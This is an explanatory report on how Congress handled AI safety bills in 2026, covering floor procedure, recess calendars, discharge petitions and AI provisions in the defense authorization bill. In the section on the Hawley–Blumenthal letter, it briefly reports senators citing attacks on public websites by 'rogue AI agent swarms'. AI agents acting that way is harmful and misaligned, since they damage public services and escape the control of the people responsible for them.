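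The Senate was still passing other legislation. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported on 1 October that two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate and gone to the House. By then the senators had left Washington, and Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November. Schatz thought the Senate should return early if AI caused a catastrophe before then, and otherwise take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

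### What a failed request achieves

Neither sponsor could count on success, and Warner plainly expected to fail, but a request takes almost no effort. It needs no committee and no cosponsors, and a senator in the minority can make one. It also forces an opponent to object in public and usually to explain why. On 16 September, Kennedy learned of one opponent of a kill switch and what that opponent disliked about the text. Warner learned that Cruz wanted less power for the board and a federal answer to state laws, which can help anyone drafting the next version.

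The publicity can also put pressure on the objector, and occasionally that is enough to get a bill through. In November 2025 the Senate agreed by unanimous consent to the Epstein Files Transparency Act on the same day that the House passed it by 427 votes to 1. The act ordered the Justice Department to release its records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The president had fought the bill for months, but by then no senator was willing to block it. Paul and Cruz were willing to block an AI bill, and neither seems to have suffered much politically for it.

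A failed request doesn't show how much support a bill has. The Express Tribune reported in a headline that the US Senate had blocked Kennedy's bill, but the request recorded only Kennedy's and Paul's positions, not those of the other 98 senators. Some of them may have wanted the bill to pass, while others may have opposed it and been happy to let Paul take the blame. A senator can also object to passing a bill without debate and still vote for it later. In the "Spy Fridge" dispute, the objection went against a large majority, if the sponsor's count of 99 to 1 was right.

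Kennedy saw no Republican interest in acting, while Warner said that everyone he spoke to wanted to act. Both could be right, because Warner was talking about whether Congress should do something, and a senator can want that and still reject every proposed bill. A cloture vote would have put all 100 senators on record about a particular bill. None of the AI safety bills got one in September, so there is no firm count of how many senators would have voted for any of them.

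### The Hawley–Blumenthal letter

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to get a vote on S. 2938, their bill to create a testing program in the Energy Department. In the letter to congressional leaders that Solender reported on 15 September, they argued that recent attacks on public websites by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger, and that Congress could not put off a law on frontier AI "much longer".

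Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to the leaders because the Senate's customs left them few other options. Any senator can get around a committee by introducing a new bill with the same text and having it placed directly on the calendar. But senators normally leave it to the majority leader to call bills up from the calendar, so the two would still have needed Thune, who holds that post, to call up theirs. They could also have offered their text as an amendment to another bill on the floor, but that too depends on which bills the leader brings up.

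The letter didn't get them a vote before the Senate left two weeks later. Hawley continued to make the case in a *Washington Post* op-ed on 29 September, which called for mandatory testing of models before release. Roll Call described him that day as "at least one Republican" who supported this, which suggests the bill was far from the 13 Republicans it might need. Hawley also said he would introduce a separate bill on AI companies' liability. S. 2938 had been pending for about a year, so the September rush alone can't explain why it had no vote. Thune, who would have had to give the bill floor time, was meanwhile helping to negotiate a rival text.

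### How a bill reaches the House floor

A House majority can pass a bill in two days, while the Senate takes more than a week. The House minority can't filibuster because the majority can vote to end debate whenever it wants. The hard part is getting the bill to the floor, and the Speaker has most of the power over that.

The House usually takes up a contested bill under a special rule, a resolution that sets how long members will debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The Rules Committee writes the rule. In the 119th Congress, the committee had nine Republicans, whom the Speaker chose, and four Democrats. The House can normally adopt the rule by simple majority the day after the committee reports it, and pass the bill that afternoon. The Republican majority in 2026 was so small that a few Republicans could defeat a rule if every Democrat voted against it. But those Republicans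 couldn't use this route to bring up a bill the Speaker didn't want.

Suspension of the rules is quicker still because it needs no special rule, but it requires a two-thirds vote. If all 431 members who held seats in early January 2026 had voted, a bill would have needed 288 votes, or every Democrat and 75 Republicans. That would be hard for the FRONTIER Act but probably easy for the AI bills that the Science Committee approved over the summer, several of them without a vote against. A bill to put CAISI into law could likely have passed in 40 minutes on any day Speaker Mike Johnson chose. But Johnson decides which bills come up under suspension, and Solender reported that he had signaled by mid-September that the House would do nothing on AI before its recess. On 29 September, after a White House lunch with technology executives, he promised "steady hands" and no legislation.

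#### The discharge petition

Members who want to overrule the Speaker can use a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from its committee and forces a vote. The bill must have been in committee for 30 legislative days. A member then files the petition, and 218 members, a majority of the full House, must sign it. Their names are public. After the 218th signature, the petition waits another seven legislative days. A signer can then announce plans to call it up, and the Speaker must schedule the vote within two legislative days. Organizers often write the petition for a special rule instead of the bill itself so that they can set the terms of debate.

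The calendar matters because the waiting periods are counted in legislative days. A legislative day runs from the time the House convenes until it adjourns, so days when it doesn't meet don't count. During a recess, the House holds about two very short sessions a week, which usually do count. A six-week recess might therefore use up a dozen legislative days, and the organizers would be trying to collect signatures from members who were at home campaigning.

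The Epstein bill shows that a discharge petition can work and that a Speaker can slow it down. Its sponsors were one signature short in September 2025 when Johnson sent the House home. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat who had promised to sign, won a special election on 23 September, but Johnson didn't swear her in until the House returned on 12 November. She signed that day. Johnson could have made the sponsors wait out the seven legislative days, but he brought the bill to the floor under suspension within a week.

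On the January figures, a discharge petition for an AI bill would have needed five Republican signatures if all 213 Democrats signed. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors, so with their signatures it would have been two short. But some Democrats disliked the bill's limits on state law, and the Republican sponsors might not have signed either, since cosponsoring a bill is much easier than signing a petition against one's own Speaker. Republicans who signed would also have been forcing a House vote on a bill that still needed 60 votes in the Senate.

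By December 2026, the petition was no longer an option for the newest proposals. Its two waiting periods add up to 37 legislative days, so even if the House had met every calendar day, a bill introduced after 27 November could not have completed them before the Congress ended on 3 January. This ruled out the petition for the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft on 4 December.

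## Recesses and deadlines in the 2026 election year

AI researchers and companies went public with their warnings around 8 September 2026, and the midterm elections were on 3 November. Between those dates, the Senate met for business on ten days and the House on three. One contested bill can take seven days in the Senate alone, so Congress had very little time to pass a new law. The House had planned to meet on about four times as many days, but Speaker Mike Johnson canceled most of them on 3 September, shortly before the warnings.

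### The published calendar and what changed

House leaders released their 2026 calendar on 18 November 2025, and Senate leaders released theirs the next day. The House planned an August recess from 27 July to 28 August, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. It planned to finish its pre-election work on 1 October and return on 9 November, according to Roll Call's *House unveils 2026 calendar as election year nears* (2025). The Senate planned to stay in session through the first week of August and return on 14 September, according to Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025). The table shows the actual schedule from late July and the original plan for the weeks after the election.

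| Dates | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July–7 August | Recess | In session |
| 10–28 August | Recess | Recess |
| 31 August–4 September | In session | Recess |
| 7–11 September | Recess | Recess |
| 14–18 September | Met 14–16 September | Met 14–17 September |
| 21 September–2 October | Canceled | Met on six days |
| 5 October–6 November | Recess | Recess |
| 9 November–18 December | Five weeks planned, ending 17 December | Two days planned in the first week; target end 18 December |

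During a recess, each chamber holds very short meetings called pro forma sessions. These get around the constitutional rule that neither chamber can break for more than three days without the other's consent. The Senate held 11 of them between 10 August and 10 September, according to Senate Democrats' *Schedule for Pro Forma Sessions and Monday September 14, 2026* (2026).

In the 15 weeks from 27 July to 8 November, the two chambers met for business on the same day only three times, on 14, 15 and 16 September. Congress could still pass a law. The Senate approved a temporary spending bill before leaving in early August, the House passed it on 1 September while the senators were away, and the president signed it the next day. The bill didn't have to go back to the Senate because the House accepted the Senate's text. When the chambers disagree on a bill's text, each change made by one has to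 wait until the other is back in session.

#### How the House lost two weeks

On 1 September, Johnson told reporters that the House would work "all the way through September", according to ABC Audio's *Speaker Johnson, in reversal, cancels House votes, leaving few days in session* (2026). Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, had predicted that the schedule would change. On 3 September, House leaders canceled the weeks of 21 and 28 September. They later canceled the votes planned for Thursday 17 September, according to CBS News' *House cancels votes, cutting week short before adjourning until after midterms* (2026).

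Part of the reason was that the House had finished its most urgent job, passing a spending law to keep the government open until 11 December. Some argued that this removed the need for a long September session, according to Roll Call's *House plans quick September exit* (2026). Members in close races also wanted to go home and campaign.

Johnson's decision came before the warnings, so he can't have made it to avoid responding to them. The House probably would not have spent the lost weeks on AI anyway. On 2 September, when Republicans still said they were staying, Semafor's *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work* (2026) reported that they expected to act only on must-pass bills. Under the next day's notice to members, the schedule could change if the Senate adopted a budget resolution. House leaders were therefore prepared to bring members back for a bill they wanted, and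 could have done so for AI after the warnings.

At 40 minutes each under suspension of the rules, the eleven AI bills from the House Science Committee would have taken 7 hours and 20 minutes, plus the votes. The House could have fit them into the two canceled weeks, and perhaps into the three days it did meet.

### Counting the days

The House originally planned to work three weeks between the warnings and the election. That is about 12 days at four days a week, which is how ABC Audio counted the week of 14 September. Canceling two weeks removed about eight days, and canceling the Thursday of the remaining week removed one more, leaving three.

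The Senate planned to meet from 14 September to 2 October, a period with 15 weekdays. Senate Democrats' *Senate Schedule* shows that the Senate met for business on ten of those days, four in the first week and three in each of the next two. It skipped two Fridays, one Monday and the last two planned days.

| Period | House, original plan | House, actual | Senate, original plan | Senate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
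| 8 September to 3 November | About 12 days (3 weeks × 4) | 3 | 15 weekdays (3 weeks × 5) | 10 |
| 4 November to 3 January | About 20 days (5 weeks × 4) | Not over | Up to 22 weekdays (2 + 4 weeks × 5) | Not over |

The second row leaves out Thanksgiving week, when both chambers normally go home. It also counts every weekday in a Senate working week as a meeting day, which is probably too many, judging by September. Leaders can also add days, as they did in the first week after the election, when the Senate met through Thursday instead of stopping on Tuesday. Even so, Congress had planned more working days for the two months after the election than for the two months before it.

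The House's election recess was seven full working weeks long, although Solender and CBS News called it six. The House held its last votes on 16 September and planned to return on Monday 9 November, which left 53 days without votes. The first full week began on 21 September and the last on 2 November. The six-week figure probably excludes election week, since ABC Audio described "six full weeks of campaigning". The original calendar included five of the seven weeks, so Johnson added two. The Senate's break, from 1 October to 8 November, was 39 days, two weeks shorter than the House's.

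On 5 December, the original calendars had two working weeks left. The House had eight days, 7 to 10 and 14 to 17 December, and the Senate had ten weekdays ending on the 18th. Government funding would run out on 11 December, the end of the first week.

The December end dates are only targets. A new Congress begins at noon on 3 January unless the old one sets another day by law, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House of Representatives Schedule* (2026). Such a law can move the first meeting, but it can't extend the old members' terms, which the Constitution ends at noon on 3 January. Leaders could therefore call votes during the 15 days from 19 December to 2 January if they were willing to keep members in Washington over Christmas.

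### What competed for the time

House Republicans were already short of time to pass their bills in early summer. On 8 June, the Washington Examiner's *House GOP faces growing legislative backlog ahead of midterms* (2026) estimated that they had about a month of working days left before November. The bills still waiting included government funding, a highway bill, a farm bill, $70 billion for immigration enforcement and an extension of the law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. The article attributed much of the backlog to canceled votes and disorder on the floor.

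Three months later, on 9 September, Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that the farm bill and the surveillance law would wait until after the election, along with the annual defense policy bill. The surveillance programs had already lapsed. House leaders had canceled two weeks of votes despite this backlog, so AI was only one of several subjects they put off.

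Nominations took up much of the Senate's time because the Senate, unlike the House, confirms judges and senior officials. In the two weeks before the August recess, senators worked on a resolution to consider 74 nominations as a group, which saved them from debating each one. When they returned on 14 September, their first vote was on ending debate over a district judge in Ohio, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Thursday, September 10, 2026* (2026). A vote to end debate on a cryptocurrency bill was due the next afternoon.

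Semafor reported that Majority Leader John Thune wanted to use the autumn for that bill and one on college sports. He was also short of the 50 votes he needed for a budget resolution, which would let Republicans pass a spending bill without Democratic support. The spending bill might have included a voter ID requirement. The Senate had declined to advance a photo ID bill in an overnight session that ended on 8 August, according to States Newsroom's *US Senate leaves town for recess after passing stopgap spending bill* (2026).

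#### The college sports bill

With ten days of session, the Senate had room for about one contested bill that autumn. Thune used it for the Protect College Sports Act, S. 4668. The bill was pending business on at least five of the ten days, including 28 September, when senators were using up the debate time left after a cloture vote. A significant number of Republicans wanted to amend the bill, which made it harder to pass.

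The replacement text for the bill was called the Cruz–Cantwell substitute, after the two leaders of the Commerce Committee, who disagreed over AI during the same weeks. Thune gave their committee's bill much of the September session once they had agreed on a text, which suggests that he might also have found time for an AI bill if they had agreed on one. But President Trump was calling warnings about AI a hoax, and Thune, a fellow Republican, might not have wanted to fight him over the issue in an election year, even with a finished text.

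### What members said in mid-September

Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed to Congress's unfinished work when Associated Press reporters spoke to him about AI for *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 15 September 2026). He asked whether Congress had dealt with election security, balanced a budget or even passed one, and said, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

Members of Congress had been arguing about everything on Scott's list for years, and a few more weeks in September would not have been enough to balance the budget. His point is better evidence of disagreement in Congress than of a lack of time. Mark Warner gave another explanation: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

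The AP article quotes a handful of politicians and does not count how many members of Congress expected or wanted a bill, so Stanciuc's statement that the AP had "canvassed Congress" makes it sound more like a survey than it is. The article also reports that lawmakers in both parties agreed that more guardrails were needed, although even narrow attempts at regulation had failed.

John Barrasso spoke most directly about the calendar, telling Roll Call that day that the obstacles included the tight timeline and the Senate's other priorities, as well as the lack of a solution. The Senate would meet on only eight more days before the election, barely enough for one contested bill. Even with more time, it would still have needed a solution to vote on.

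### How an election changes incentives

Members of the House run for reelection every two years, and a member in a close race may lose votes by staying in Washington. Leaders have a reason to let these members go home to campaign, because the leaders' own jobs depend on holding the majority. In September 2026, House Republicans also had a party convention to attend in Dallas.

Leaders also choose votes with the campaign in mind. In the week of 31 August, House Republicans planned votes to support their election message, including one on a resolution condemning socialism, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such a resolution unites Republicans and may divide Democrats. A vote on AI safety could have divided Republicans and united Democrats. A Republican who voted yes would have gone against the president, while one who voted no on a measure such as a shutdown switch would have opposed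 an idea that polled well. If no vote was held, candidates could say they were concerned about AI without taking a side.

Democrats had less to fear from such a vote, and some were already campaigning on the subject. At a reelection rally on 13 September, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of "the crushing weakness of our politics", and the AP presented AI as his example. He was also pressing for sweeping action, so there is no reason to think he wanted Congress to fail, but a bipartisan law signed by Trump in October would have made it harder to campaign on that weakness.

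An election can also make one side wait for better terms. A party that expects to win also expects to gain committee chairs and control of the agenda in January, so it has less reason to accept a weak bill in September. Ted Lieu was already proposing an AI committee that would exist only if Democrats won the House. But Democrats could gain only so much by waiting in 2026, because even with both chambers they would need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster, and Trump could veto their bills. A party that expects to lose has more reason to pass bills before January. Semafor reported on 9 September that some House Republicans expected a last attempt at a party-line budget bill if they lost their majority. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said the amount of work after the election would depend on the outcome and on "what people's desires are to be here".

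Elections don't always slow Congress down. In 2026, both chambers had passed a new funding law by 1 September, although the old one ran to 30 September. This removed the threat of a shutdown, which Gringlas (2026), in *Congress averts a government shutdown ahead of the midterms*, called "politically perilous". Voters would have noticed a shutdown within days and blamed somebody for it before the election. In 2008, when the financial system was close to collapse, Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October, a month before a presidential election. The warnings about AI, by contrast, described a future danger, and a member who ignored them could reasonably expect to reach November without being blamed.

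### Canceling a recess

The leaders who set a recess can cancel it. On 5 June 2018, in another midterm year, Senate Majority Leader Mitch McConnell announced that he was canceling most of the August recess, which was due to run from 6 August to 3 September. He didn't need a vote or a new law. More than a month later, the Senate's website still showed the old dates, according to Roll Call's *The Senate Calendar Still Is Not Updated to Reflect Canceled Recess* (2018).

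McConnell wanted the time for nominations and spending bills, which his party already supported. He also had an electoral reason to keep the Senate in session, because Democrats and their allies were defending 26 of the 35 Senate seats up for election that year and would lose more campaign time than Republicans. Senators still got a short break in early August.

Members who aren't leaders have much less control over a recess. In July 2026, Scott and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, threatened to object to the August recess unless the Senate passed the voter ID bill. A simple majority can vote to adjourn over such an objection, although the Senate rarely needs a roll call to adjourn (Everett, 2026, *Everyone wants something from Thune*). The Senate blocked the bill and left for the recess anyway.

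Thune could have kept the Senate in session in October 2026, and Johnson could have restored the House's two weeks. The Constitution also lets the president call Congress back on "extraordinary occasions." But neither Johnson nor Trump saw a need for new rules on AI. Thune did want a bill, but his talks had stalled, so extra days in October would have given him time to negotiate, but the Senate would have had nothing yet to vote on.

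## The annual defense bill as a route for AI provisions

A proposal that can't get its own floor time can still become law as part of a bill that does. For AI policy, the most promising such bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and recommends how much to spend, although separate bills provide the money. Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, according to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

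On 8 December 2026 the House Armed Services Committee released the compromise text of the defense bill for fiscal 2027. Its 4,110 pages include three measures on AI chips, as well as water projects, forest management and a US Space Academy. Defense bills from earlier years included a law on global catastrophic risks and a steering committee on advanced AI. But negotiators have rejected other AI proposals with powerful supporters, including one that President Trump wanted.

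### How a provision gets into the bill

Members and advocacy groups start sending requests to the two armed services committees early in the year. With Honor, a group that supports military veterans in Congress, included two requests on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its March list, *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026). AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One request would add an assessment of progress toward AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. The other would expand the duties of the department's chief AI officer to include threats from AGI.

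In the House, the Armed Services Committee's seven subcommittees write sections on their own subjects, and the committee's chair puts together a draft called the chairman's mark. The fiscal 2027 bill is H.R. 8800, according to the committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page. The committee unveiled the bill on 26 May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It approved the bill late on 4 June after heated debates over the war in Iran, Roll Call reported in *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026).

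A provision included at the subcommittee stage can last until December. A pilot program on making biological products near the front line appeared as Section 223 of a House Armed Services subcommittee text and as Section 233 of the compromise. That subcommittee text also had a section on AI incidents at the Defense Department.

Any House member can file an amendment to the defense bill with the Rules Committee, which decides which ones get a vote. Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would rewrite a section of the fiscal 2019 defense act on how the military coordinates its AI research. Support from both parties doesn't guarantee a vote. Picon (2026), in *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments*, reports that the committee blocked floor votes on a bipartisan plan for an energy security bureau at the State Department and on amendments about wind power permits.

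The Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own version. On the Senate floor, the senators in charge of the bill collect widely supported changes into a manager's amendment, which lets the Senate adopt many at once. In 2026 the bill stalled before that point. Democrats objected to the war and the bill's cost, and on 14 July they voted against starting debate, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Three months later, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's version. Senators outside the committee had therefore had no chance to add an AI provision on the floor.

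#### Who can keep a rider out

The chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee lead private negotiations over the final text. Before they accept a provision on another subject, they normally consult the leaders of the committees that handle that subject, and an objection from one of those leaders usually keeps the provision out. Party leaders in both chambers also have a say because they have to find the votes for the bill. Sponsors who add a provision to the defense bill avoid a separate floor vote on it, but they need private approval from several of these leaders.

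Party leaders can change the deal very late. In December 2025 Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, publicly accused Speaker Mike Johnson of letting Democrats remove a provision on FBI investigations of political candidates. She later said the provision had been restored after she talked to Johnson and Trump, according to Fox News.

Leaders then put the agreed text into a bill, which doesn't have to be one that either committee approved. In 2025 the House used S. 1071, which began as a Senate bill to remove one man's remains from a veterans' cemetery in Texas. This saved time because the text went back to the Senate as a House amendment to a Senate bill. Senators therefore couldn't filibuster the motion to take it up and could force only one 30-hour round of debate instead of two.

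The table shows when each opportunity to add an AI provision closed in 2026.

| Stage | Date in 2026 | Who could let a provision in |
|---|---|---|
| House committee markup | Ended 4 June | A majority of the House Armed Services Committee |
| House floor | Amendments chosen by 30 June; passage 22 July | The Rules Committee, then a House majority |
| Senate floor | Debate blocked on 14 July | The bill's managers, or a senator with enough votes |
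| Talks between the chambers | Until early December | Armed services leaders, party leaders and the chairs concerned |
| After the compromise text | From 8 December | Party leaders, by reopening the deal |

Most of the AI safety bills came too late for the earlier stages of the defense bill. Members introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the day after the House passed its defense bill. The AI Safety Board bill and the Sanders–Casar ban followed in September. S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, dates from September 2025, so its sponsors had time to try to add it at every stage.

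A proposal that misses those stages can still get into the bill. In August 2026, after the House had passed its version of the bill, Trump announced plans for a NASA-led Space Academy. The December text authorizes the academy and puts NASA's administrator in charge of it. An AI proposal could have entered the same way if the leaders and committee chairs had accepted it.

### The catastrophic risk law of 2022

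Congress has long used the annual defense bill, the NDAA, to address very large dangers. LawAI, a research institute, cites the Nunn–Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their nuclear weapons. The program began as a proposed amendment to the NDAA, and Congress later used the NDAA to expand it.

The closest precedent for the AI safety bills is the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in June 2022, and it became law that December as part of the fiscal 2023 defense bill. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of events that could set back human civilization or cause human extinction, and to report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. They also had to plan how to keep people alive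 and basic services running after such an event.

The act covers threats from emerging technologies alongside pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. The research organization RAND published the first assessment in October 2024 and treated AI as one of six main hazards. But the law gives duties only to government agencies, so few companies had a reason to lobby against it.

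The sponsors were also unusually well placed, because Peters chaired the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and Portman was its senior Republican. The defense bill's negotiators would normally have asked them whether they objected to a rider on disaster planning. Hawley and Blumenthal lacked this advantage with S. 2938, because neither led the Commerce Committee or the Energy and Natural Resources Committee.

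### What Congress kept and dropped in 2025

The fiscal 2026 bill, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, has a subtitle on artificial intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Section 1535 ordered the Defense Department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, led by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must study where the most advanced AI is heading, including the possibility of AGI, compare American progress with that of rival countries, and propose how the military should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027, four weeks after the 119th Congress ends.

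The steering committee deals with some of the same dangers as the AI safety bills, but only as they affect the military. For example, it can recommend that commanders keep the ability to override an AI system, but it can't require a company to build a system that can be overridden. This limit also made the committee easy to include in the defense bill, because the armed services committees have jurisdiction over the military's own use of AI and didn't need approval from the Commerce or Judiciary committees.

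Other parts of the 2025 law affect companies more directly. It bans certain foreign AI products, such as those from China's DeepSeek, from Defense Department systems, and it restricts American investment in Chinese technology. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), a law firm's guide, found that the law heavily emphasizes adopting AI quickly but gives some attention to its risks.

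#### The attempt to override state AI laws

In late 2025, Trump and several leading House Republicans tried to use the annual defense bill to preempt state AI laws. Neither chamber had put preemption in its own version, so negotiators would have had to add it. The Senate had rejected a similar measure in July while working on a tax and spending package. Members of both parties opposed the new attempt, according to MeriTalk, and Hawley called it "terrible". In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise acknowledged that the defense bill was not the best place for it. The text released on 7 December omitted preemption, and Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws four days later.

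The president and the House majority's leaders backed preemption while Congress was settling the final text. Its late start alone can't explain why it failed, because the Space Academy also arrived late. Preemption would have lost the defense bill votes in both parties, while few members had a reason to vote against the bill because of the academy.

#### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act got further before it failed. It would have required makers of advanced AI chips to offer them to American customers before selling them to buyers in China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 bill, but the House version had no similar provision, and the negotiators left it out. Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported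 the act, while the chipmaker Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it.

A rider that only one chamber has passed is in a weak position in these talks, because its opponents can hold to their own chamber's text unless its supporters offer something in exchange. The supporters of chip controls returned in 2026 with stronger backing in the House.

### The fiscal 2027 bill

The House passed H.R. 8800 on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Nearly all Democrats voted no, mainly because of the war in Iran. If two members had switched from yes to no, the bill would have failed on a tie. Republican leaders therefore had very little room to include a provision that some of their own members disliked.

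House Republicans made agreement with the Senate even harder. The rule for debating the defense bill provided for attaching the SAVE America Act, a voter ID bill, before the defense bill went to the Senate, where the voter ID bill lacked the votes to pass. The December compromise avoids this problem because it is a new bill. Michael Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of its nine divisions is named after the voter ID bill.

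#### Controls on AI chips

The compromise included three bills on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over exports of advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern", and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to those countries for 18 months. The government was already allowing some sales of the H200, an older and less powerful chip, to China on a case-by-case basis. The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips abroad, to make smuggling harder. The MATCH Act would push American allies to stop selling certain chipmaking machines to China.

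By mid-July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills with substantial support from both parties. Senators had also put them in the manager's amendment to their own defense bill. The amendment stalled when Democrats blocked debate, but negotiators could see from it that senior senators accepted the texts. Supporters also compromised by cutting the ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months and softening the MATCH Act, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

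Senator Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, gave the last approval. He chairs the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills but waited for Scott's consent, which he gave on 3 December, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The text came out five days later. As a committee chair, Scott could have held up measures that the leaders of both chambers wanted.

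Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bills gained momentum after revelations about personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former executive of the company Megaspeed. US officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information. The controversy may have made the bills harder to oppose, but their supporters also had three texts that a House committee had already approved.

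The chip measures matter for catastrophic risk because training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips. Restricting sales could reduce the number of organizations able to build one. Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting the same chips over the internet from data centers in other countries, so the compromise would also have the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. The measures would not affect how American companies test their models. If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales would expire around June 2028.

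#### Other AI provisions

Most of the other AI provisions in the compromise concern the military's own systems. Section 234 sets up a pilot program for software that automatically checks how well the data used by AI systems is protected. Section 226 sets requirements for the autonomy of unmanned ships, and Section 241 calls for a plan for drones and autonomous capabilities in reconnaissance units. The Defense Department would also study its need for semiconductors.

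Senators also sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defense bill, a proposal tied more closely to the safety debate. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that this debate had made the effort more significant. Competing companies that agreed to delay a dangerous model could be accused of collusion, so an exemption might make such an agreement possible. But a broad exemption could also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to keep prices up or competitors out.

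Shepardson and Freifeld's account of the compromise doesn't mention an antitrust exemption, or testing, licensing or shutting down frontier models. None of the nine divisions is named after an AI bill. Reporters could have missed a short provision on the day the bill came out, since it runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the last division, "Other Matters", would be a natural place for one. But the text is very unlikely to contain a licensing system or a ban on superintelligence, because either would need many pages and would have been major news.

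#### Why chips got in and frontier models did not

Chip exports to a military rival are more relevant to defense than the safety testing of a chatbot, which may have helped the chip bills. But the same defense bill also covers forests and dams, so a weak connection to defense did not rule a provision out. Industry opposition can't explain the difference either, because technology companies fought all three chip bills.

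A better explanation is that the chip bills' supporters had won over the people whose approval they needed. A rider on frontier models would normally need the consent of Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who lead the Senate Commerce Committee. In the House, it would need the consent of Speaker Johnson and the leaders of the Energy and Commerce Committee. Disagreements among largely the same people had kept AI safety bills from getting a markup or a floor vote. Attaching the text to the defense bill would have saved its sponsors floor time, but they would still have had to settle those disagreements.

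John Thune's role supports this explanation. He helped decide what went into the year-end legislation, so he could have looked for a place for the AI safety draft he was negotiating with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar if the three had reached a deal. The compromise was released ten weeks after the 29 September report that their talks had stalled. Congress was away for almost six of those weeks, but senators and their staff can negotiate during a recess.

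H.R. 9363, the bill to put CAISI into law, would have been easier to attach to the defense bill because it imposed no duties on companies. But the negotiators would first have had to settle CAISI's funding, a question the House Science Committee had put off, and the Senate Commerce Committee would have had to agree.

The table compares the main AI proposals that members tried to pass through the defense bill.

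| Proposal | Fiscal year of bill | Support before the final talks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 2023 | Sponsored by both leaders of the Senate committee concerned | Enacted |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | 2026 | Within the armed services committees' own subject | Enacted |
| Preemption of state AI laws | 2026 | President and House Republican leaders; in neither chamber's version | Left out |
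| GAIN AI Act | 2026 | In the Senate version only | Left out |
| AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | 2027 | House committee approval; in the Senate manager's amendment | In the text of 8 December |

### Why water projects and forests got in

Two of the nine divisions have almost nothing to do with defense. Division G is the Sam Graves Water Resources Development Act of 2026, and Division H is the Fix Our Forests Act. The compromise also includes a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042 and aviation safety rules that members wrote after a fatal air crash.

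Congress usually passes a water resources bill every two years. It authorizes the Army Corps of Engineers to build and repair dams, harbors and flood defenses. Many members therefore have a project in it for their district or state. The fiscal 2023 defense bill also included one. Adding the water bill can win votes for the defense bill, which is useful when the House has passed its own version by only four votes.

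The Fix Our Forests Act would speed up forest thinning to reduce wildfires. The House passed it 279 to 141 in January 2025, and the Senate Agriculture Committee approved a version that October. Its supporters then had more than a year to settle the differences between the two versions. They may have lacked floor time in the Senate, but both chambers had examined the text.

On 7 December 2026, Thune said a single package was the only way to pass bills that committees of both chambers and both parties had already agreed on. Earlier in a Congress, he said, the Senate could have passed some of them one at a time, but now it was "out of time", as quoted in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026). A package could therefore help finished bills that had run out of time to pass on their own, but it couldn't help the Senate's AI safety draft, which had stalled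 in September, or the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft on 4 December.

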